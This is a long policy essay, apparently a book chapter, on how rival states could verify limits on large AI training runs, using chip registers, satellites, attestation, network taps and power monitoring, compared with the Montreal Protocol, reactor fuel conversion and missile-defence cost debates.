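Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, the level at which an American executive order of 2023, since revoked, made companies report their training runs. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and perhaps 40% of that in real training. A run of *C* operations on *N* chips, each sustaining *r* operations a second, takes

*T* = *C* / (*N* × *r*).

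A run that reaches the limit takes about 29 days on 100,000 chips and about 290 days on 10,000. A country breaking the rule would therefore have to hide about 10,000 chips for most of a year, or conceal the run inside a large data centre its rival already knew about.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, write that monitors have to confirm that declared runs happened as described, that known data centres did nothing else of importance, and that nobody has a large hidden stock of chips. They conclude that states could eventually do this with six largely independent methods, some technical and some relying on people. They also expect that cheats could get around the technical methods until research has made substantial progress. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that the EU, the United States and China already require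 some reporting by developers, but that this doesn't replace outside checks.

### Finding the chips

The simplest tool is a register in which each country lists its AI chips and their locations. Inspectors count the chips, and cameras show whether any are removed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory rather than relying on finding secret data centres, partly because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites. Inspectors could start counting immediately if governments let them in. New chips are also fairly easy to track, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced ones. However, China is developing its own AI chips, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories too.

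The register's weak point is the chips that companies bought before it existed. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use a count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which researchers have traced 15.7 million to their owners. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for, a hundred times as many as the example requires. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is.

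Satellites can help detect large sites. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and usually has cooling towers or big water-cooled machinery, which look odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres. With 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a shipping container. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, software that examined satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones.

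Electricity records show a data centre as a heavy load that hardly changes between day and night. But smelters and cryptocurrency mines have the same pattern, and a government hiding a site would probably control the records too.

These methods stop working at about the site size where the rule starts to matter. The 10-megawatt figure also comes from a single analysis of buildings that nobody was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might conceal between 10,000 and 100,000 chips, but they add that intelligence agencies may be able to find sites that researchers using public information can't.

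### Finding out what the chips ran

Once monitors know where the chips are, the most direct method is to have each chip identify the program it has loaded. A chip that supports attestation holds a secret cryptographic key. It computes a hash of the program, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program, and signs the hash with its key. The monitor then checks the signed hash against the program the developer declared.

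Baker and colleagues think that attestation could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, and some of the security features it needs are already common. But China would have to trust that an American chipmaker had not tampered with its own product, and the United States would have to trust a Chinese chipmaker in the same way. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) point out in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that monitoring through a chip's own activity counters needs tamper-resistant software that does not exist yet.

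Another option is to watch the cables. Chips in a large training run exchange data constantly, so a device on the connections can record much of what they do. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes a system for two governments that trust none of each other's chips:

1. Network taps copy the data going in and out of the servers and turn it into hashes. The monitor receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data.
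2. The operator states which hashes belong to which piece of work.
3. Later, the monitor picks some records at random. The operator must load the original data into isolated computers inside the facility.
4. Those computers check the data against the hashes and re-run the work to see whether it produces the declared result. Each government supplies some of the computers, and their answers must match.
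5. The monitor learns only an answer in a form that both sides agreed on beforehand, such as whether the work belonged to a declared run.

The operator can't invent an innocent record afterwards because its hash would be wrong. Checking a random sample is also effective. If 1% of the records are false, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

However, sampling can only test work that passed through a tap, so guards would have to make sure that nobody had wired any servers around it. Re-running work on different chips can also give slightly different answers, because the chips round numbers in a different order. Monitors must therefore allow small discrepancies, and a cheat might be able to exploit that allowance.

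Accidental faults would also make violations harder to identify. In a working draft, Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of pieces of work a day. If one in a million fails because of a fault, there will be a few false alarms every day, and a cheat can blame a real violation on a fault. Cankaya therefore proposes that the two governments agree in advance on how to investigate a mismatch, with the operator disclosing more at each step until the governments can tell an error from a deception.

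Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* outlines a similar scheme, with special hardware in data centres and a separate data centre that both sides have verified and can use for confidential calculations. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing facilities "a tall order", and Cankaya's design tries to avoid needing them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a design, still only a schematic, for the device that would record the traffic.

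Scher and Thiergart also favour a much blunter method, in which engineers could give groups of, say, 128 chips fast connections within the group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry users' questions and the model's answers, which are short pieces of text, but not the far larger updates that chips exchange during training. This needs only minor changes to existing technology and no access to anyone's code. However, researchers are working on ways to train models over slow connections, which would gradually make the limit less useful.

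### What the 2026 prototypes can do

Some of these ideas have now been tested in the laboratory. Kimpson and colleagues examined whether a power meter outside a chip could establish an upper limit on the chip's hidden work. In the worst case, on Nvidia A100 chips, the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's full capacity for declared work. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a simpler number format that the chip processes faster. Power readings leave this uncertainty because the energy used per operation depends on the number format, the data and the voltage, all of which the operator controls. When monitors could also re-run the declared work and impose other restrictions, the figure fell to about 6%.

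These are upper limits, and a real cheat might manage less. But if the result held for H100s, 6% of peak capacity in a data centre with 100,000 of them would be enough to complete an undeclared run of 10²⁶ operations in just over six months. The power meter is therefore useful mainly in combination with other checks.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, asked the easier question of whether a chip was doing its usual work or something else. A sensor recorded the electric current of one Nvidia H200 while it answered users or sat idle, and software then flagged anything that looked different. The software caught nearly all the hidden training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in several ways, and rarely raised a false alarm. Two other teams had used labelled examples to teach their software to recognise training. According to Kimpson, their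 software did well except on disguises that were not among those examples.

Kimpson's method depends on an uncorrupted recording of the usual work. If the operator secretly trains a model while the monitors are recording, the software can treat training as normal and raise no alarm. Monitors can test the alarm by running some training themselves, but this doesn't expose every corrupted recording. The experiment also used one chip and a small model, and it didn't include an opponent who adjusts the disguises to beat the detector, as a government would.

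Larger trials are under way. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the hardware firm's pilot, which combines network taps and re-running on a rack of H200s. The start-up Lucid Computing is running tests in which a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes both failures and successes. Amodo has an interest in sounding hopeful because it works in this field. Its account gives no results from either project.

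### Inspectors and whistleblowers

Governments might not need to wait for these technical methods. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors who worked beside the staff of laboratories and data centres, examined the hardware and questioned employees would make an unapproved training run as hard to hide as a plane taking off in front of an air traffic controller. The comparison is generous, because the machines in a data centre look the same whatever they are running. But engineers have to plan a big training run, write code for it and keep it going, and inspectors can ask them about that work. Scher and Thiergart agree that physical access can often make up for missing technology. They think most of the methods they reviewed need years of research before they can be used.

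Whistleblowing needs no new technology. Suppose a secret run involves 500 people, and each has a 0.5% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, there is a 92% chance that at least one will. With 50 people, the chance is only 22%. But a government would choose loyal people and could threaten their families, so their decisions would not really be independent. Baker and colleagues therefore consider whistleblower programmes ready to use but of uncertain value. If AI systems take over more of the engineering, fewer people will need to know about a secret run.

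Intelligence agencies can investigate without anybody's permission. Their evidence is harder to use, because showing it to other countries may reveal how the agencies got it.

### Oversight, proof and infrastructure

In November 2026 a group that included both Chinese and Western researchers published a joint paper on the subject. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, discuss three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Applied to the rule on training runs, the names suggest roughly this division:

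- Oversight would include inspectors, auditors and protected whistleblowers, whose findings are only as good as their access and independence.
- Proof would include attestation, hashed records and re-running, where the monitor can test the evidence without having to believe the operator.
- Infrastructure would include registers of chips, limits on the connections between them, and data centres built so that outsiders can check them.

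Like the zero-knowledge test for warheads, zero-knowledge proofs could let rivals show that they are complying with limits on AI without revealing their secrets. The legal website Lawfare argues that the United States and China could use this approach to check compliance with an AI treaty. But these methods cannot yet reliably detect cheating. Kimpson and colleagues cite work showing that an imitation of an AI model can pass some of these proofs with few resources.

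Shih and colleagues also examine how to turn a broad aim into a specific claim that somebody can check. A monitor could test the claim that "this data centre did no training in March", but "China is developing AI responsibly" is far too vague. They say the methods differ in maturity and need more research and testing, and they want both countries to help develop them. The researchers don't speak for their governments. The seismologists who met during the Cold War had no power to ban nuclear tests either, but negotiators later relied heavily on their work.

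### A limit that has to keep falling

Even perfect monitoring of the 10²⁶ limit would gradually become less useful, because engineers keep finding ways to train equally capable systems with less compute. Suppose the amount needed halves every year. To go on catching systems as capable as those it caught at the start, the limit would have to fall at the same rate:

| Years after the agreement | Limit in operations | H100s needed to reach it in one year |
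|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 7,900 |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 2,000 |
| 5 | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 250 |

At the start, a cheat willing to spend a year on the training run would need a site close to the smallest size reliably recognisable in satellite images. After five years, a site with ordinary air conditioning would be enough, and newer, faster chips would further reduce the number needed. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the part of the system most likely to fail as the limit falls. They expect tracking new chips and monitoring known sites to hold up much better.

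*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a panel of experts revise the limit regularly, and lower it when a new model matches an older one's test results with less compute. It points out that the European Commission can already update the threshold in the EU's AI law without full parliamentary approval. Rival states have no such authority above them, so each revision would need a new agreement. Because the most efficient training methods are trade secrets, the panel might also be working from old figures.

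How much this matters depends on what the rule is for. More efficient methods also let a very large training run produce a more capable system, so whoever trains the most advanced system will probably still need an enormous number of chips. With a fixed limit, each country could therefore still get warning of the other's biggest projects. The limit would do much less to stop the spread of systems with a particular dangerous capability, because more and more developers could build one without reaching it.

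Compute is also only a rough guide to danger. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts can confirm independently, but nobody has a comparable way to detect a harmful outcome from AI before it happens. A meter that helps show how much computing a developer did cannot show whether the resulting system would help someone build a weapon.

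### Better checks, new worries

The article in War on the Rocks, published in August 2026, argues that the familiar problems of verification aggravate one another in AI, so that easing one can make another worse. Under the rule on training runs, for example, American monitors might doubt that a Chinese run stayed within its declared size and ask for detailed records of chip use. Those records would also show how quickly China could mobilise its computing power in a crisis and which facilities support its armed forces. China would therefore want to release less detail, which would bring back some of the doubt.

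Better analysis doesn't necessarily end the argument. An AI system that can find a hidden training run in rough records may also be able to work out a laboratory's research timetable from them, especially if they are combined with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers. The monitors can also store the records and analyse them again years later with better tools. China therefore has to consider what future systems might learn, which gives it a reason to release even less. The agreement's opponents in Washington can then point to the remaining uncertainty and demand more.

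The transparency-security trade-off applies here too, but the technology under inspection also improves the inspectors' tools. The article's proposed remedy is "filterability", which means that the inspected country can confirm for itself what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Cankaya's system partly provides this because the confidential data never leave the building. However, the number and timing of the hashes could still show when a laboratory was busy, unless the taps sent them at a constant rate.

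No AI agreement has given anyone the chance to observe this cycle, and War on the Rocks calls it a conjecture that monitoring can be filtered well enough against a hostile state. The X-ray scanner at Votkinsk offers some reason for optimism because it measured little more than the inspectors needed.

### Nvidia's suspected backdoor

A device can also add to mistrust before anyone installs it. In May 2025 members of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to include a way to verify their location. Its supporters wanted to catch people smuggling restricted chips to China. In July the White House's AI plan also recommended exploring location checks.

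The usual method of checking a chip's location relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with its secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds must have come from a chip no more than 1,000 kilometres away. The owner can make the chip seem more distant by delaying the reply, but can't make the reply arrive early. Several servers can narrow down the area, but not to the exact building. Scher and Thiergart warn that someone who extracted the key could reply from a different place.

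In July 2025 the United States allowed Nvidia to resume sales to China of the H20, a chip it had weakened to comply with US export controls. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain what it called the risk of backdoors in the H20, meaning hidden ways for an outsider to access or control the chip. The regulator cited calls in Congress for chips to be tracked, and said that American experts had described Nvidia's location and remote shutdown technology as mature. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors or "kill switches", and that building them in would help hackers.

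The regulator published no evidence of a backdoor. China also wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips, and officials later discouraged purchases of the H20, so the accusation may have been partly an excuse. But the suspicion had some basis, because American politicians were openly proposing to use the chip to enforce American policy, and a buyer can't easily look inside an advanced chip to confirm that it contains a location check but no remote off switch.

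That makes the dispute an imperfect guide to how a mutual agreement would work. Under the Chip Security Act, one country would design the check, run it and receive the information, and its rival would get nothing in return. Under the rule on training runs, engineers from both countries could examine the device and both governments would receive its reports. Separate devices that each side can take apart may be easier to accept than a feature built into an American chip. Baker and colleagues usefully suggest that any device that can also enforce a rule should need approval from several parties before it acts.

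Congress had not passed the Chip Security Act by the end of 2025. That December, Nvidia announced software that would let customers monitor their own chips, including their location. Customers could choose whether to install it, and Nvidia said the software could not shut a chip down. A voluntary tool helps an honest owner keep track of equipment but does little to catch a smuggler, who would not install it.

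### What the two governments have agreed

Demand for better tools has also come from inside the AI industry. According to the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 that called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research, which is the use of AI systems to develop better AI systems, through international coordination. The signatories wanted governments to be able to slow down and to have the tools to make a slowdown credible. Their letter shows that many people close to the work take the problem seriously, but they could not commit their employers or China to anything. The institute recommended that the United States use its talks with China to prepare verification measures.

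According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, China announced a dialogue on AI as a result of the US and Chinese presidents' summit in Beijing in May 2026, but Washington at first issued no matching statement. After the presidents' next summit, in September, both governments announced the dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are nearly identical, but the White House wrote "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, where China wrote "AI". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording.

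The announcements left most of the practical questions open. InfoCom, a Greek technology news site, noted that the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents it would cover or what information each side would share. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, who said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be before one told the other. In the same report, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the summit's limited results may be close to the most that current relations allow. He thinks the United States is ahead in AI but China is near enough to believe it can catch up. A country in the lead is unlikely to be keen to warn a rival that close behind.

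By November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said that the two countries had established the dialogue and were setting up the incident channel, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a Russian state media report. He also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. None of this requires either country to declare a training run or admit a monitor, and the channel works only if the country with the incident chooses to use it. The exchange on testing may be a more useful start for verification, because monitors can't confirm that a model has passed a test until both governments agree on what the test is.

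## Can a device remove the reason to compete?

Checking on a rival matters less when nobody gains much by breaking the rule. In the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, a state arms because going ahead alone is worth 5 to it and mutual restraint only 4. A substitute gives people what they wanted from the dangerous technology in a safer form. If that adds 2 to the value of restraint, restraint is worth 6, and the state no longer gains by arming while its rival holds back. A defence instead lowers the value of going ahead alone, but the rival can raise that value again by building something the defence cannot stop. A substitute such as a new refrigerator coolant avoids this problem because nobody is trying to defeat it.

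### A new coolant

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were used in refrigerators, insulating foam and spray cans because they were cheap, nonflammable and nontoxic. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs drift up into the stratosphere, where sunlight splits them and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, the gas that blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Scientists have since estimated that uncontrolled emissions could have destroyed up to two-thirds of the ozone layer by 2065. Like a herdsman on Hardin's pasture, a country that used CFCs got all the benefit of its own use but shared the harm with everyone else.

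The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs in the late 1970s. According to the environmental news site Dialogue Earth, DuPont identified a replacement called HFC-134a in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. DuPont then suspended its research on alternatives. *Du Pont*, a campaign group's hostile case study, says the company did so once Ronald Reagan became president, because it no longer expected any regulation. This was a sensible business decision because HFC-134a cost several times as much to make as the CFC it replaced, and a refrigerator maker that used it would have paid the extra cost itself while everyone shared the benefit of protecting the ozone layer.

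HFC-134a was known before the Montreal Protocol was signed in September 1987, but factories began to produce it in quantity only around 1990. DuPont did not announce that it would phase out CFCs until March 1988, as INSEAD's *DuPont's Choice* (2026) recounts. Falkner (2005) describes how the chemical companies raced each other for the new market once the treaty existed.

DuPont had commercial reasons to oppose a national rule on CFCs but accept a worldwide one. In 1987 it told Congress that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation". If a rule had bound only American companies, DuPont would have lost customers to foreign competitors. A worldwide rule would force those customers to buy something more expensive, which DuPont was well placed to sell. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, argue that CFCs were becoming less profitable anyway, and that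 international regulation offered DuPont and a few other producers better markets. They also credit the discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica and the threat of new American laws, without which DuPont might have left its patent unused.

The patent still helped the diplomats. Governments would probably have been much slower to promise deep cuts if nobody had known how to keep food cold without CFCs.

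### What the treaty added

ACHR News' *The 1990s*, from the American air-conditioning trade press, reports that 24 countries signed the first version of the protocol, which required them only to halve CFC production by 1998. Members soon tightened it, requiring rich countries to stop nearly all production by 1996 and poorer ones by 2010. MIT Technology Review argues that these clear dates mattered a great deal because companies could predict when customers would need alternatives and invest accordingly.

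The protocol also made it costly to stay outside. Members had to stop buying CFCs from countries that had not joined, and later stopped buying refrigerators and other goods that contained them. An invented example shows the effect. Suppose a country saves 2 by staying out and using cheap CFCs, but would lose 5 if every other country refused to trade these goods with it. If members make up a share *m* of its market, it loses 5*m*, so it should join when

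5*m* > 2, which means *m* > 40%.

Each country does better to stay out when membership is below 40% and to join when it is above 40%. The trade rule therefore turns a Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt, in which the main task is to get enough countries to join at the start.

Grants lower the threshold further. If a grant covers half the cost of switching, the country saves only 1 by staying out and should join once members make up 20% of its market. In 1990 the members set up a fund to pay poorer countries' extra costs, and rich countries have since contributed more than $4 billion. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after both had refused to join without this kind of help. The protocol now has 198 parties, including every member of the United Nations.

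As Weinberg would have expected, the new coolants had a drawback. HFC-134a does not harm ozone, but a tonne of it warms the climate more than a thousand times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide over a century. In 2016 the members agreed to cut back HFCs as well. They could do this fairly quickly because they already had the meetings, the fund and the trade rules.

### Someone was still making CFC-11

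In May 2018 scientists led by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that CFC-11, which foam makers had used, was disappearing from the air only about half as fast as it had before 2012. The slowdown was unexpected because countries were reporting almost no production.

The scientists made the discovery by comparing how much CFC-11 sunlight destroys each year with how much the total in the atmosphere falls. The atmosphere held about 5 million tonnes, and sunlight destroys about 2% of it, or 100,000 tonnes, a year. If the total falls by only 30,000 tonnes in a year, people must have released about 70,000. Some of this leaks legally from old refrigerators and buildings, but those leaks should shrink over time. The scientists calculated that emissions had risen instead, and after 2012 were about 13,000 tonnes a year, or roughly a quarter, higher than before.

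Scientists need monitoring stations close enough to detect individual plumes of a gas, because a worldwide average does not show where the gas comes from. Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* reports that stations in Europe, North America and Australia recorded signs of falling emissions nearby. Stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan recorded spikes that grew after 2012. Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* describes how researchers used weather data to simulate each plume's path. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) traced the pollution mainly to the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Emissions there were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, and this rise accounted for 40%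 to 60% of the global increase.

The study could not identify the industry responsible. But the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* notes that an environmental group and the *New York Times* had already reported that Chinese foam makers were using CFC-11, and that the Chinese authorities had closed some illegal plants. By 2019 emissions from eastern China had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes a year, close to their earlier level. Global emissions had fallen from nearly 70,000 tonnes a year to about 52,000.

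The exposure probably helped cause the drop, since the drop came so soon afterward. China faced no formal penalty, but the evidence embarrassed it, and it had the power to close the factories. Air sampling also avoids most of the trade-off between transparency and security. The stations were in other countries, needed no permission from Beijing and revealed nothing about Chinese industry except the banned gas.

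The episode also exposed two weaknesses. The substitutes had changed DuPont's interests but not those of every small foam maker, for whom CFC-11 was still cheap and effective. About six years also passed between the start of the rise and the first published warning. The Conversation (2019) points to gaps in the monitoring network. Nobody has fully explained where the rest of the increase came from.

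### Reactors that cannot supply a bomb

Research reactors produce neutrons for experiments and making medical isotopes. Many built in the 1960s and 1970s ran on highly enriched uranium, or HEU, in which at least 20% of the atoms are uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Some used uranium that was more than 90% uranium-235, which a thief could put into a bomb. Since 1978 the United States has helped operators switch to low-enriched uranium, or LEU, which is less than 20% uranium-235.

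The operator wants neutrons and has no use for a bomb, so it loses little by switching fuels if the new one performs as well. But a reactor needs roughly the same amount of uranium-235 in the same volume, so lowering the enrichment from 93% to 19.75% means fitting in about 4.7 times as much uranium altogether (93/19.75). Engineers therefore had to develop much denser fuels.

By April 2020, 33 countries and Taiwan had got rid of all their HEU, and nearly 7 tons had left civilian sites, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The Final Stretch* (2020). The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as roughly enough for one bomb, so this material could have made at most about 280 bombs. More recently the NNSA, the part of the US Energy Department that runs the programme, counted its 111th reactor, at Kyoto University, but its count includes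 reactors that closed. World Nuclear News' *IAEA highlights work to convert research reactors* gives 71 conversions since 1978. The two counts come from different organisations and dates, but they suggest that about a third of the 111 reactors closed rather than converted.

The remaining reactors are harder to convert. NNSA's *Qualification of New LEU Fuels for Research Reactors* explains that many have unusual designs or need more performance than any approved LEU fuel can give. The National Academies' *Reducing the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium in Civilian Research Reactors* (2016) counted 112 still to convert or close, with a target date of 2035. In 2016 the programme hoped to qualify its new uranium-molybdenum fuel by 2022. In June 2026 American officials were still discussing how to qualify a high-density fuel for three reactors, as NRC's *Closed Meeting with DOE NNSA on HEU to LEU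 Conversion* (2026) records. Kazakhstan was testing new fuel for a fourth, according to the National Nuclear Center of the Republic of Kazakhstan's *Advances in IGR Reactor Conversion Program* (2026). Russia runs many of the others, and its cooperation with the United States on converting them largely stopped after 2014.

Nuclear News' *NNSA removes HEU from legacy Venezuelan research reactor* (May 2026) reported another small success, the removal of Venezuela's last 13.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium (HEU) from a reactor that had been idle since the early 1990s. The National Academies prefer removing HEU to guarding it, because guarded material can still be stolen if security lapses.

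As with CFCs, the better product needed government action to spread. The US government paid for much of the work and took back used fuel, and from 1992 American law allowed HEU exports only to operators who had agreed to convert once a suitable LEU fuel became available. The programme also does not address the arms race. The world has more than 1,200 tonnes of HEU, nearly all of it in weapons programmes and naval fuel, so 7 tons is well under 1% of the total.

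### The fuel that was supposed to be harmless

In 1946, the American Acheson-Lilienthal report, on which the Baruch Plan drew, proposed an international authority to run every dangerous part of the nuclear industry, including uranium mines and enrichment plants. Countries would keep the safe parts, but a power reactor could hardly count as safe if its fuel was also bomb material.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* suggested "denaturing" the fuel, much as industrial alcohol is made undrinkable with an additive. A chemist can often remove the additive from alcohol, but the one in nuclear fuel would be another isotope of the same element, which behaves identically in chemical reactions. To remove it, a country would need a plant that separates atoms by their slight difference in weight. According to the report, a country that seized a denatured power reactor might need two or three years to turn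 the fuel into a few bombs, which would give other countries time to react.

Time magazine called denaturing the "heart & soul" of the plan. On 9 April 1946, twelve days after the report came out, Oppenheimer, Bethe, Seaborg and nine other bomb-project scientists issued a correction, which the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) reproduces. They estimated that building a separation plant and processing enough fuel would take one to three years, and warned against counting on even one year if such plants already existed. Denaturing, they wrote, could make international control more flexible but "cannot of itself eliminate the dangers of atomic warfare". In June Bernard Baruch told the United Nations, in *The Baruch Plan* (1946), that the public seemed to have overestimated denaturing.

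The original proposal made more careful claims than its readers did. It said that no atomic energy programme could prevent its operators from making bombs if they wanted to, and that about half of all nuclear power would have to come from the dangerous plants that made the fuel. It relied on the authority to watch for secret separation plants, and without the authority there might be no warning time.

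The basic idea turned out to be sound for uranium. The additive is uranium-238, which dilutes the uranium-235. A bare sphere of weapon-grade uranium can sustain a chain reaction at around 50 kilograms, but a sphere enriched to only 20% needs more than 700 kilograms, which is impractical for a bomb. Today's low-enriched research fuel is in effect denatured uranium. Like the contaminants Weinberg suggested, it works better against thieves than against states. At 20%, about nine-tenths of the work of enriching natural uranium to weapon grade is already done, and a state with centrifuges can do the rest.

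Plutonium was the main disappointment. Its denaturant is plutonium-240, which builds up when fuel stays in a reactor for long. Plutonium-240 atoms often split spontaneously and release neutrons. A plutonium bomb squeezes the metal and starts the chain reaction at the best moment. A stray neutron can start it too early, so the bomb blows itself apart before much of the plutonium has reacted.

A chain reaction that starts too early still causes a nuclear explosion, though. The National Academy of Sciences' *Management and Disposition of Excess Weapons Plutonium* calculates that even if the reaction started at the worst possible moment, a simple design like the Nagasaki bomb would yield one or a few kilotons, however much of the unwanted isotope it contained. At one kiloton, the radius of destruction would be about a third of Hiroshima's. Better designs would have higher yields. Reactor plutonium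 also gives off more heat and radiation, but a builder could cope with both.

The United States had tested a bomb made with reactor-grade plutonium in 1962. According to the Department of Energy's *Additional Information Concerning Underground Nuclear Weapon Test of Reactor-Grade Plutonium*, it worked and yielded less than 20 kilotons. The government kept this secret until 1977. The test is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because "reactor-grade" was then a broad category that could include purer plutonium than today's power stations produce. The physicist Alexander DeVolpi argues that heavily used reactor plutonium is effectively demilitarised, since no army would want it in a military-quality weapon. He may be right about armies that can get better plutonium, but a terrorist or a desperate government might accept a yield of one kiloton.

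### Reagan's shield

On 23 March 1983 President Reagan asked American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Under the resulting Strategic Defense Initiative, or SDI, researchers explored lasers, particle beams and interceptors, many of them based in space, for destroying Soviet missiles in flight. SDI was meant to end the vulnerability of American cities, which Wiesner and York had said no technology could remove.

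In 1987 the American Physical Society, the main professional body for American physicists, published a study of the lasers and particle beams by a panel with access to secret data. The panel concluded that every candidate needed at least a hundredfold improvement in power, beam quality or both before anyone could seriously consider it for missile defence. It also concluded that, even in the best circumstances, scientists would need a decade or more of intensive research just to judge whether such weapons could work and survive an attack. SDI's managers called the panel too pessimistic. The study also did not cover rocket-propelled interceptors, which the managers now planned to deploy first.

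Interceptors faced a different problem, which was price. In 1985 Paul Nitze, by then advising Reagan's secretary of state, set the test that a defence must be "cost-effective at the margin". The defender can win a spending race only if stopping one more warhead costs less than adding one. Decoys make this difficult. Above the atmosphere there is no air to slow a light balloon, so it follows the same path as a heavy warhead. If each warhead travels with ten balloons that the defence cannot tell from it, the defender has to shoot at 11 objects instead of one.

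A defender can avoid the decoys by hitting missiles soon after launch, but the attacker can build rockets that burn out faster. If an interceptor has half as long to reach its target, it covers half the distance, so the defender needs about four times as many satellites to keep one close enough.

SDI's defenders replied, reasonably, that the shield did not have to be perfect, because a Soviet general who could not predict which warheads would get through could not plan a reliable first strike. They also hoped that thousands of small, mass-produced interceptors, known as Brilliant Pebbles, would lower *D*. They were promising much less than Reagan had, since an imperfect shield would strengthen deterrence but leave cities exposed. Some supporters add that fear of SDI pushed the Soviet Union into concessions. The record is mixed. In 1986 Gorbachev refused a sweeping disarmament deal because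 Reagan would not confine SDI to the laboratory, but the next year he signed the INF Treaty without that condition. By 1993 the United States had spent about $30 billion on SDI, and it ended the programme without deploying a shield.

### Ten missiles for $730 billion

President Trump ordered a new national missile shield in January 2025. He later called it the Golden Dome and said it would cost $175 billion. In May 2026 the nonpartisan Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that a system with the abilities he had asked for would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* reports that the system would include 7,800 interceptors in orbit, which could engage only ten targets at once. This orbital layer alone would cost about $730 billion, according to Washington Technology's *Golden Dome plan would cost $1.2 trillion,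 CBO finds* (2026).

On these figures, the defender needs 780 interceptors, costing $73 billion, for each missile launched at the same time. The number is so high because the interceptors orbit the Earth, and most are over the wrong place at any moment. They also have to fly low, where traces of air slow them and pull them down. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that they could burn up within about five years, which would mean some 1,560 replacements a year. If an attacker added an eleventh missile and silo for as much as $500 million, and the defender's costs grew in proportion, the defender would have to spend about 146 times as much to counter it.

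General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, told lawmakers that outside estimates simply multiply the cost of old systems, according to NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026). The CBO called its own analysis "one illustrative approach" because the government has published few details of the design, according to AP's *Trump's 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026). Tom Karako, a missile defence expert at a Washington think tank, also questioned the analysis's assumptions about the number and type of interceptors. Still, costs would have to fall more than a hundredfold to pass Nitze's test in this example. Guetlein has also told Congress that the space interceptors might be left out of the final design because of their cost, as Federal News Network's *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* (2026) reports.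 Congress had provided about $25 billion by then, and the Pentagon was asking for $17 billion more.

The CBO expected such a shield to protect the United States much better than its current defenses do, but not to be impenetrable, particularly against a large attack by a major power. A shield is more promising against a country with only a few missiles, such as North Korea, because that country can't easily afford to add hundreds. Even then, the defender has to spend far more than the attacker.

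In 2018 President Putin presented a nuclear-powered cruise missile, an underwater drone and a gliding warhead, and said that Russia had developed them in response to American missile defences. He may have wanted some of them anyway, as Gray would suspect, but all three are designed to evade the kind of shield the United States was building.

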